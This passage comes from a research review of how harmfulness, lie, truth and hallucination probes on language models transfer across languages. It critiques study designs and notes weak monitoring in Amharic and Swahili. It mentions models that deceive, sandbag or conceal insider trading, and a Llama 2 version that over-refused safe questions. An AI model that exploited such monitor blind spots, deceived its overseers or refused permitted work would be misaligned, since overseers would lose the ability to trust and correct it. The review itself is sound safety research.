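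The phrase "not representation failures" in the study's title goes further than the evidence. In the text, Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. A model could still represent harm more weakly or more crudely in Swahili than in English. The study's harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as a request for tips on staying healthy. A probe can distinguish these from requests for help with crime by topic alone, without detecting whether anyone intends harm.

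Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, written or edited. Their best classifiers for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.93 on one collection of these prompts and 0.90 on another. But they had to pair the prompts with the same kind of Alpaca instructions, so the harmless half of the test was no harder. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots. Prompts on these topics are worded less directly than many requests about weapons, so the scores may depend partly on alarming words.

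### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest*, a set of English prompts that separates alarming words from harmful requests, to identify models that refuse too readily. It has 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe questions, which they made by editing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person.

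Balani and Panda ran an easy test and a hard test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. The easy test used 200 harmful instructions from AdvBench, which is also one of the sources of PolyRefuse, and 250 instructions from Alpaca. The hard test used the 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions from XSTest. For each test, they fitted a logistic regression to the final-token activations of the English prompts and ran it on machine translations into nine other languages. The AUROCs were:

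| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
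| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, the average drop from the easy test to the hard one was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource languages. On Aya the drops were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. The 95% interval for Amharic on Qwen, 0.50 to 0.60, includes chance.

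An operator could reset the threshold in each language to allow 5% false alarms on questions like XSTest's safe ones. If the scores for safe and unsafe questions are normally distributed with the same spread, the Qwen probe would then catch about 97% of the unsafe questions in French, 30% in Swahili and 8% in Amharic.

The easy test probably doesn't require much understanding of harm. Balani and Panda found that prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 on it, compared with 0.53 on the hard test. On Aya, the best layer for the easy test was the third of 32. In the word-translation and reading-comprehension experiments described earlier, content affected the final token only from about the middle of the network. A probe that works at layer 3 is probably using something simpler than the meaning of the request, though length can't fully explain its performance.

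This objection applies less to the layers that Aziz and colleagues used, because they chose those layers for their effect on refusal. But refusal can also depend on alarming words. Röttger and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe questions and partly refused another 22%. They attribute these refusals to the model's oversensitivity to particular words. A direction that controls refusal could therefore still respond more to a prompt's wording than to its intent.

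### The same weakness in English

Tsatsos (2026) reports lower AUROCs on English prompts than the 0.997 on XSTest that makes the problem look specific to low-resource languages. The paper, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, is mainly about whether a probe still works after the model is trained further. Tsatsos trained probes on the English XSTest prompts in four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, each time holding out one type of safe question, such as figures of speech, and its unsafe counterparts. AUROC on the held-out prompts ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that saw only the text.

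For English, Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation, so a probe can train on questions of the same type as the ones it is tested on. This is probably one reason their figure is higher, although the models and tokens they used also differ. Their 0.997 is therefore a poor guide to how an English probe would handle a new kind of alarming but harmless question.

Tsatsos then ran the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, another English collection, which contains benign prompts that sound harmful as well as toxic ones. AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, about as low as Balani and Panda's results for Swahili and Telugu. At the default threshold, the probes behaved as follows:

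| English prompts | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Toxic prompts from OR-Bench | 59–81% |
| Benign prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful | 29–42% |
| Ordinary Alpaca instructions | 0–3% |

The false-alarm rate on the benign prompts was even higher, 38–68%, when Tsatsos applied the same probes to distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. An operator who tested only on Alpaca would see almost no false alarms and might conclude the monitor was ready to use.

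Thresholds did not carry over between the English collections either. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe questions caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because the toxic prompts had lower scores. Aziz and colleagues found a similar downward shift in low-resource languages, but language cannot explain the shift Tsatsos found. Some of a probe's apparent failure in a new language may therefore come from a change in the kind of prompt. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the false alarms may be labelling mistakes.

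Balani and Panda also cite work by Dominik Schwarz that used English prompts and matched the harmless requests to the harmful ones in topic and form. They report that a probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 on these prompts. If probes do poorly on closely matched prompts even in English, low-resource languages may be worsening an existing weakness.

### Other differences between the easy and hard tests

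Balani and Panda's two tests use different harmful prompts, AdvBench's instructions in the first and XSTest's short questions in the second. The harmless prompts change too, although Balani and Panda write that the tests differ only in how much the wording reveals the meaning. AUROC could fall because safe questions with alarming words score too high, or because XSTest's unsafe questions are less blatant than AdvBench's instructions and score too low.

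Comparing AdvBench with XSTest's safe questions, and XSTest's unsafe questions with Alpaca, would separate these explanations. If AUROC in Amharic stayed high in the first comparison, where only the harmless prompts change, hard negatives could not be the main cause of the drop.

Balani and Panda also trained a new probe for the hard test. They used the layer with the best result in English, which on Qwen was layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 of 28 for the hard one. Late layers tend to carry more language-specific information, and in earlier work on refusal, Bashkir and Tajik best matched English at different layers from the one the researcher had chosen. Layer 23 could work well for English but poorly for Amharic. Results for the hard test at every layer would show how much the choice of layer matters.

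Another problem is that Balani and Panda tested the probe on translations of its training prompts. A linear classifier with 3,584 inputs can usually fit any labels for 450 prompts perfectly, including random ones. If the activation for a French question is close to that of its English original, the probe may classify it correctly because it has already learned the original's label. Amharic translations would benefit less, because their activations are probably less similar to the English ones. Some of the gap between tiers may therefore reflect how close the translations' activations are to those of the originals, which would be irrelevant to a monitor that sees new requests.

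Balani and Panda penalise large weights fairly strongly, which limits such memorisation but doesn't rule it out. Keeping the same questions out of the training set in every language would solve this. Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from training prompts and tested it on separate ones, so this problem doesn't affect their main result.

Balani and Panda also describe XSTest incorrectly. They call its 200 contrast questions safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, which would make all 450 questions safe. In the original paper, the contrast questions are the unsafe ones, and the instructions that Röttger, Kirk and Vidgen supply with the data identify unsafe prompts by a type that begins with "contrast_". The mistake is probably only in the description, because Balani and Panda correctly treat the 200 contrast questions as harmful and the other 250 as harmless.

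### Translation errors as an explanation

Balani and Panda translated their prompts with NLLB-200-distilled-600M, a small translation model. If a translation drops the distinction between killing a person and killing a Python process, a probe can't recover it, and the failure comes from the translation rather than from how the monitored model represents harm.

To check this, they translated the prompts back into English and measured chrF, a score out of 100 based on how many short sequences of characters two texts share. Languages with lower chrF had larger drops in AUROC on Qwen (r = −0.75), but most of this was due to Amharic, which had the lowest chrF and the largest drop. Without it, the correlation was −0.46 and not statistically significant. Languages with similar chrF also had very different drops:

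| Language | chrF | Drop in AUROC on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.035 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.204 |

After controlling for chrF, Balani and Panda still found a correlation between resource tier and the drop, of 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya. Their p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, are slightly too small for nine languages and one control variable. The usual test gives 0.056 and 0.049, on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold. But leaving out Amharic raises the Qwen correlation to 0.86, so the pattern doesn't depend on that one extreme case.

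Tokenizer fertility complicates this result. When the researchers controlled for fertility as well as chrF, the correlation with tier fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither was significant. Fertility also had no significant effect when they controlled for chrF and tier. On Qwen, Hindi's fertility is close to Amharic's but its drop is much smaller, which counts against fertility as the only explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence on Aya, where the two languages differ more in fertility. Nine languages are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much.

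More seriously, chrF can't detect the errors that matter most for XSTest. Suppose a translator renders "kill time" word for word into a language that doesn't have the idiom. Translating it back restores "kill time", so chrF is perfect, but the translated question is now about killing. The study would still label it harmless and count an alarm as a false positive. Translation can also make a question easier, since asking where to buy a can of coke is no longer ambiguous in a language with different words for the drink and the drug.

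Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, show how often translation can erase a distinction. They took short English statements from a collection of reasoning problems, reversed each one by adding or removing a "not", and translated both versions separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong. Of 710 pairs translated into Swahili, 63 were identical with a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model and 113 with a 3.3-billion-parameter one. A translator from a different family produced 67 identical pairs. In Spanish and Hindi, neither NLLB model produced more than five.

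These counts don't apply directly to Balani and Panda's study. Wang and Hu didn't test the 600-million-parameter model, Telugu or Amharic, and the larger NLLB model did worse than the smaller one in Swahili, so size doesn't reliably predict performance. The statements were also rather artificial, and many contained words joined by underscores. When Wang and Hu replaced the underscores with spaces, the number of identical pairs among the 275 affected statements fell from 63 to 31, though they also changed the batch size.

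The results show that the method of checking translations matters. One check translated each Swahili sentence back into English and used a second model to judge whether the meaning was the same. It accepted both versions in only 3 of the 113 pairs from the larger NLLB model. Another check, based on the similarity of sentence embeddings (vectors meant to capture a sentence's meaning), accepted both in 78 pairs. Back-translation can therefore reveal a lost negation if the check compares meaning. Counting shared characters works poorly because a missing "not" changes few of them.

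Aziz and colleagues also relied on embedding similarity between back-translations and the English originals. Scores ranged from 88 to 98 out of 100, but some translations may still contain serious errors. Such errors would usually make harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate, so they are more likely to explain a low AUROC than a high one.

A simple calculation suggests how much of Balani and Panda's result translation could explain. Suppose the probe would reach an AUROC of A with perfect translations, but translation makes a share q of the questions in each group uninformative, with scores spread evenly over the harmful and harmless ranges. The measured AUROC is then

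(1 − q) · A + q / 2

If A is 0.98, about the level for Vietnamese, translation errors would have to blur the meaning of 40% of the questions to produce the Swahili result and 87% to produce the Amharic one. If the errors reversed the meaning, half as many would be enough. The larger NLLB model gave identical Swahili translations for 16% of Wang and Hu's pairs, but the share of faulty translations could be higher, because two different translations can both be wrong.

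XSTest's structure offers another way to estimate how much of the drop translation errors could explain. Three of its ten types of safe question depend heavily on word choice: homonyms, figures of speech, and violent verbs with harmless targets. If translation ruined all of these and their unsafe counterparts but nothing else, an AUROC of 0.98 would fall to about 0.82. That is close to the Swahili and Telugu results but far above the Amharic one. Translation errors could therefore account for a substantial part of the drop in Swahili and Telugu, but to do the same in Amharic they would have to affect nearly every type of question. AUROCs for each question type would help, because errors of this kind should lower the AUROC mainly in those three types.

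Balani and Panda give good reason to doubt that a probe has found a robust representation of harm just because it can tell harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts. Their estimate of how much worse probes perform in low-resource languages is much less reliable, since translation errors, the choice of layer and the overlap between training and test questions could all exaggerate the gap.

### Prompts that native speakers corrected and adapted

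For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, which reduced the risk of translation errors. The same annotators then wrote adapted versions with the same harmful intent but local phrasing and context, to test whether models handle literal translations better than requests worded as a local user might write them.

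For English and for each African language, they computed the same difference of averages that gives a harmfulness direction. They then measured how much of the English difference, r_en, was present in the difference for the other language, r_L:

retained signal = 100% × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

The value is 100% if the differences are identical and zero if they are at right angles. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones, on average, along the English direction. At layer 16, the values for literal and adapted prompts were:

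| Language | Mistral, literal / adapted | Llama, literal / adapted | Qwen2.5, literal / adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Cultural adaptation made little difference. It lowered the retained signal slightly in Hausa and Twi but had no consistent effect in Amharic or Swahili. The models' average probability of producing a standard refusal was also about the same, at 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. The signal was already weak in the literal versions, so local phrasing can't be the main reason for the poor match with English. Uncorrected machine translation can't be the main reason either.

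Oppong and colleagues also found that the literal and adapted prompts differed from safe prompts in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. They suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to their safety mechanisms. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because the researchers compared both versions with the same safe prompts, and paired versions concern the same subject. The directions would probably be similar even if the models understood the topic but not the harm.

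The low retained signal seems hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen and Llama models and found AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. Suppose the mean scores of harmful and safe English prompts are three standard deviations apart, and scores in the other language have the same spread. Retaining 10% of the signal would then give an AUROC of only 0.58, and the 27% retained for Swahili in Llama would give 0.72.

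Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Aziz and colleagues averaged their direction over ten languages, which may remove features specific to English, and chose a layer for each model by its effect on refusal. The studies also used different harmful prompts. Finally, Oppong and colleagues compared unscaled activations. Tsatsos found that a few very large coordinates can dominate such comparisons and make the cosine similarity between two directions unstable, so he first scaled each coordinate by its standard deviation.

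The retained signal also imperfectly predicts what a trained probe would do. When Oppong and colleagues ran English probes on the African languages, the Mistral probes classified harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe with fairly high confidence, although the retained signal was negative. They also found that harmful Swahili prompts in Llama had negative scores along the English direction, even though the difference between harmful and safe prompts matched English better than in any other case. This looks like a changed offset, which a new threshold would fix.

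In most of the other cases, the direction separating harmful from safe prompts seems to have changed more than the distance between them. Dividing the retained signal by the cosine similarity gives that distance as a percentage of the English one. For literal prompts, it ranges from 28% to 60% across the three models and four languages, while most of the directions are nearly perpendicular to the English one. Harmful and safe prompts are therefore still some distance apart, but in a direction that an English probe would largely ignore. Some of that distance may reflect topic or noise, so it doesn't prove that the models represent harm.

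Balani and Panda's results leave the same question open because they never trained a probe on Amharic prompts. Their AUROC of 0.56 shows that the English probe fails in Amharic, but not that the model's own representation of harm has deteriorated. Researchers could train a probe on some of the hard questions in Amharic and test it on others, using translations that native speakers have checked. A high AUROC would mean that the model encodes harm along a different direction in Amharic, while an AUROC near chance at every layer would suggest that its representation of harm has deteriorated.

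## Tests of deception and truthfulness probes in other languages

Researchers can't translate a lie and assume that its label still holds. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and a model may know a fact in English but not in Hindi. Translated requests for help with fraud keep their label because they are harmful in any language. There is also much less evidence about deception probes outside English than about harmfulness probes. In one direct test, a probe trained on English scored every lie above every honest response in four other languages, though it may have detected the instruction to lie instead of the lie.

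### Lies and honest mistakes

Models can play characters, which makes it unclear what they believe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) therefore define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question under an ordinary assistant prompt and discarded the questions the model got wrong.

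A test in another language needs the same check in that language. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County when asked in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali. One of those wrong answers would contradict the model's own knowledge if given in English, but in Hindi it is a mistake. Across four models, about 77% of answers about capitals were correct in English and 25% in Urdu. The gap would probably be smaller for well-known capitals, since the 2,500 questions include many obscure places.

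A good probe can score poorly if the test doesn't check whether the model knows the truth. Suppose a translated test counts every false answer as a lie, but the model knows the truth for only a third of them. A perfect lie probe would score the other two-thirds like honest answers, so its measured AUROC would be ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½, or about 0.67. A probe that responds to uncertainty could do better on this test without detecting lies.

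### An English lie probe in four other languages

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on English lies about capital cities and tested it on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller relative of the Qwen model in the harmfulness studies. Nyoma usually gets lies with a role-play prompt that proposes a fiction game and tells the model to stay in character in a story where the true answer is wrong. The honest prompts ask about the same facts directly.

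Nyoma chose 48 neutral English prompts as anchors and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and each anchor's activation, at a layer about 65% of the way through the network. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to separate lies from honest answers using those 48 numbers instead of the raw activations. Nyoma had introduced this method to compare models whose activations differ in size.

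AUROC was 1.000 in all four languages. The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so length alone could have distinguished them. Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts, raising their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens to match the lie prompts, and AUROC was still 1.000.

Nyoma doesn't say how many capitals this test used. Other probe experiments in *Rift* used between 12 and 24 facts. A probe with a true AUROC of A ranks all n independent pairs correctly with probability Aⁿ, so a perfect score on 12 facts would rule out only true AUROCs below about 0.78 with 95% confidence. With 24 facts, the limit would be 0.88.

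The prompts are a bigger problem than the sample size. If the model lies only when the prompt proposes a fiction game, a probe that detects fiction games will separate lies from truthful answers perfectly. Nyoma raises this objection to another result, in which a probe trained on lies about geography also had an AUROC of 1.000 on science and history, but it applies equally to the language test. All four languages are high-resource, and a model that represents word meanings similarly across them may well represent the proposal of a fiction game similarly too.

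Matching the prompts' length doesn't remove this cue. It may also add another, because padding put about 30 tokens of filler on average in the honest prompts and none in the lie prompts. When Nyoma tested a probe trained on Qwen on Phi-3, a model from another family, padding the prompts lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies.

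Nyoma also elicited lies with a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family, so they can't be relying only on the exact wording of the role-play prompt. But both formats instruct the model to say something false as part of a game, and Nyoma didn't repeat this comparison in the other languages.

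A steering experiment also gives some reason to suspect that the probe detects fiction. Nyoma added the average difference between lies and honest answers to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. In eight attempts, the model never gave a plausible false answer. It wrote incoherent, story-like text instead, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Nyoma concludes that deception can be read from activations but that adding this difference doesn't make a model lie. A direction that mostly encodes fiction would give the same result, although strong interventions often make models incoherent whichever direction is added.

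### Deception probes tested only in English

Much of the English work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, then trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would have to rely on the model's apparent intent rather than on whether the statement turned out to be true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reports that these probes had AUROCs above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test, but sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

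Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and got much worse results. The average AUROC was 0.689 on ten deception datasets and 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On one set of questions that pressure a model to lie about facts it knows, AUROC was only 0.374. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

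They then trained 2,000 probes to find out what affects their performance. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of factual statements for 2.5%. When they chose the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. The best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721.

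All of these experiments were in English, and Natarajan and colleagues name other languages as an open question, particularly those whose speakers have different norms about deception. Translating a test changes the wording of its instructions, which was the factor that mattered most in the English experiments. Researchers who compare languages using one translation of one prompt could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language.

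Von Klinski and colleagues show how easily a lie probe can rely on the prompt. They collected 8,916 true and false answers from three models, with the false ones coming from 15 characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers followed the character's prompt, as in *Rift*. In the second, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. A third test asked for an answer in a particular format and paired a correct answer that ignored the format with a wrong answer that followed it. The AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B were:

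| What the probe learned to separate | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with reasons to be honest or to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, including answers that disobey an order to be wrong (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

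Two probes that did well in the first test did worse than chance in the second. The format test suggests one reason: many probes score obedient answers as truthful, and when a character prompt calls for false answers, the false answer is the obedient one. The last probe was trained on examples that separated truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising, and its 0.976 with character prompts is more informative.

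Researchers disagree about whether role-played falsehoods should count as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count them because users see the same false content regardless of the reason, while Natarajan and colleagues want probes that ignore harmless role-play. On the second view, a fiction game is a poor source of training examples for a deception monitor in any language.

Deployed models would more often deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B, using some prompts that order the model to deceive and others that only give it an incentive. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception.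 Instructed lies are therefore useful training data, but results on them probably overstate how well a probe would catch spontaneous ones.

The difference was larger when Luikham's probes also had to identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of misleading omissions. The probe's position also matters. At the final token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of just 0.604. A probe that does well there on instructed lies is probably detecting the instruction.

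### Truth probes

A truth probe has a simpler task because it only has to separate true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models represent this difference linearly. Their Cities dataset contains statements that place a city in the right or wrong country.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, machine-translated the Cities dataset into 15 languages and trained a separate probe in each. Accuracy in English was 0.99 on both Gemma-7B and Qwen-7B. In nine low-resource languages, it was between 0.54 and 0.81 on Gemma-7B and between 0.39 and 0.67 on Qwen-7B. A difference in the probe direction between languages can't explain the drop, because each probe was trained on examples in the language it was tested on.

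Some of the accuracies are too far below 0.5 to be due to chance with about 300 test statements. A likely reason is that Cities contains one true and one false statement about each city. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the city's label will misclassify the test statement. The probes seem to have found very little information about truth in these languages. But a model can't represent whether these statements are true if it hasn't learned where the cities are, and Li and colleagues don't describe any check of this.

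Results are more encouraging on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), a single linear classifier separated true from false statements across languages and topics. The classifier was trained on every language, so the result shows that the languages can share a truth direction, but not whether a probe trained only on English would find it.

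### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector predicts whether a model's own answer is wrong. It may do this by detecting the model's uncertainty, which would be little help in catching a confident lie. These detectors are still relevant because researchers have tested them in more languages than they have tested deception probes, and label the model's answers separately in each language.

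Datta and colleagues are best known for finding that detectors suffer much less than the models' answers do in low-resource languages. That finding comes from detectors trained in the language of the test. They also trained detectors on English alone and on all five languages together. For questions about capitals, the averages across four models were approximately as follows, using detectors that read the model's attention values:

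| Language | Correct answers | AUROC, trained in the same language | AUROC, trained in all five | AUROC, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Urdu | 25% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The models clearly represent some information about whether their Urdu answers are correct, but an English detector can barely pick it up. Datta and colleagues say this too, though it's easy to miss behind their main finding.

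The main finding also depends on how the paper compares the two drops. It divides the fall in accuracy by the fall in AUROC and gets a ratio of about five for Urdu. But accuracy can fall to zero, while a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Measured against those floors, the models lost about two-thirds of their accuracy in Urdu and the Urdu-trained detectors lost a third of their advantage over chance, so the ratio is about two. The English-trained detectors lost over 90% of their advantage, so they degraded more than the models' accuracy did.

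Training on English alone did much less harm on multiple-choice science questions. In Bengali, the AUROC of English-trained detectors was 19% below its English level, compared with 17% for detectors trained on all the languages. The detectors read the first token of the answer. On these questions, that token should be a letter from A to D in every language, but a Bengali answer naming a capital starts in Bengali script. Some of the failure on capitals may therefore come from the form of the answer rather than from how the model represents its own mistakes.

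Transfer also varies greatly between models. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors on answers to the same 772 questions in English and Arabic. They used features such as how much the activations change from layer to layer and how confident the model is in each token. On Arabic answers, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Trained in Arabic | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|
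| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The two lowest-scoring models are the ones whose developers focused on Arabic, so a model's skill in a language does not reliably predict whether an English detector will work in it. Alansari and colleagues rescaled every feature separately in each language, which should have removed any simple shift in the scores. SILMA's direction therefore seems to be rotated between the two languages. To copy the rescaling, an operator would need a collection of Arabic answers, but not labels for them.

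There may be less to detect in the lowest-resource languages. The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026) scored 96.2% in French and 98.4% in English on one benchmark with Mistral-7B, but did worse in Amharic. The paper's explanation is that the underlying models recall few facts in Amharic, which gives the detector poorer representations.

### What a convincing test would contain

To test a lie probe convincingly, researchers would first ask the model each question several times in the target language, under a neutral prompt, and keep only the facts it reliably knows. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) provides a useful statistic for this step: the share of claims the model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in the other language. This filtering can discard a lot of data. By the calculation given earlier, researchers need at least 59 honest examples to support a 5% limit on false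 alarms. If the model knows a quarter of the facts, as in Datta's Urdu test, they would have to start with about 240. General-knowledge questions are a sensible source, because *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) reports that models handle them more consistently across languages than questions tied to a particular place or time.

The honest and deceptive answers should follow the same prompt, so that the label can't be inferred from the prompt alone. Some lies should come from incentives instead of instructions, and the test should use kinds of prompts absent from the probe's training data. The honest group should also include cases that resemble lies, such as fiction and sincere mistakes, for the same reason harmfulness tests need hard negatives.

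Sincere mistakes matter especially in low-resource languages because models make so many of them there. Nyoma built a good control for such mistakes in English with two versions of GPT-2, an early and very small model. One learned the right answers but gave wrong ones after a trigger, while the other learned only the wrong answers, so both write the same false sentence when the trigger is present. Nyoma did not use this control in the language test. Researchers could train such a pair in Swahili and check whether an English lie probe responds only to the model that learned the right answers.

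The results would be hard to interpret without two comparisons. If an English-trained probe does poorly in another language, a probe trained in that language would show whether the direction is rotated there or the signal is weak. A classifier that sees only the text would show how well the wording alone predicts the label. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes this second comparison in English by training a classifier on short sequences of words and testing it on the same new dataset as the probe. Across languages, the probe would beat such a classifier too easily, since word sequences learned from English are useless on Russian text. Translating the Russian prompts into English for the classifier would make the comparison fairer.

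Finally, the test would need languages such as Swahili and Amharic, where harmfulness probes performed worst, and native speakers to write several versions of each prompt and check the labels. Luikham used a language model to judge which answers were deceptive, and even in English its judgments matched a human's on only 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions.

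## Detectors built on sparse-autoencoder features

A detector can use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activation. This could help in new languages, since a feature for threats that is active in both English and German would give the classifier the same input in both. But an autoencoder loses any information its features can't represent, and most are trained on largely English text, so using features could also make a detector worse in other languages. In the most detailed comparison across languages, the two kinds of detector did about equally well. A vendor reports that features worked better than raw activations in Japanese, but its classifiers were almost certainly trained on Japanese examples.

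### From activation to alarm

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, built detectors on Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for those models. For each token, the autoencoder's encoder turns the activation h into feature values:

z = f(W h + c)

Here W is a matrix with one row for each feature, c is a list of constants, and f sets all but the strongest results to zero. The dictionaries for the 9-billion-parameter model had about 16,000 or 131,000 features, and roughly 100 of them were active on a typical token.

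Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's values over all the tokens, which gave the classifier one list of numbers per text, however long the text was. In the version they recommend, they replaced each sum with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. A logistic regression, the only step trained on labelled examples, then classified the text from these values.

Adding up feature activations over tokens can cause problems in languages that need many tokens per word. Suppose a feature is active by accident on 1% of tokens, strongly enough to pass the cut-off each time. A ten-word English request takes about 11 tokens when translated into Mandarin and 82 when translated into Telugu, based on the fertility figures given earlier for Qwen. The feature would then be active by accident in about 10% of the Mandarin requests and 56% of the Telugu ones. A classifier trained on short token sequences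 would receive many more active features from Telugu requests, whatever the requests were about.

### What an English dictionary can miss

Detection doesn't use the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns features back into an activation. But the decoder shows how much of the activation the features preserve. It multiplies each feature's value z_i by that feature's direction d_i and adds up the results, so

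h = b + Σ z_i d_i + e

where b is a constant vector and e is the error, the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. A linear probe can use everything in h, including e. A classifier on features gets only the values z_i, so it loses any information that is in e alone.

During training, the autoencoder learns whichever features most reduce the average error over its training tokens, while keeping most of them at zero. Suppose 99% of those tokens are English and 1% are Hindi, and the dictionary has room for one more feature. An English candidate would be active on one English token in 1,000, and a Hindi candidate on one Hindi token in 20. If both remove the same amount of error each time they are active, the English feature reduces the average error about twice as much, although it is 50 times rarer within its language. The Hindi content would then stay in e, even if the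 model represents it well.

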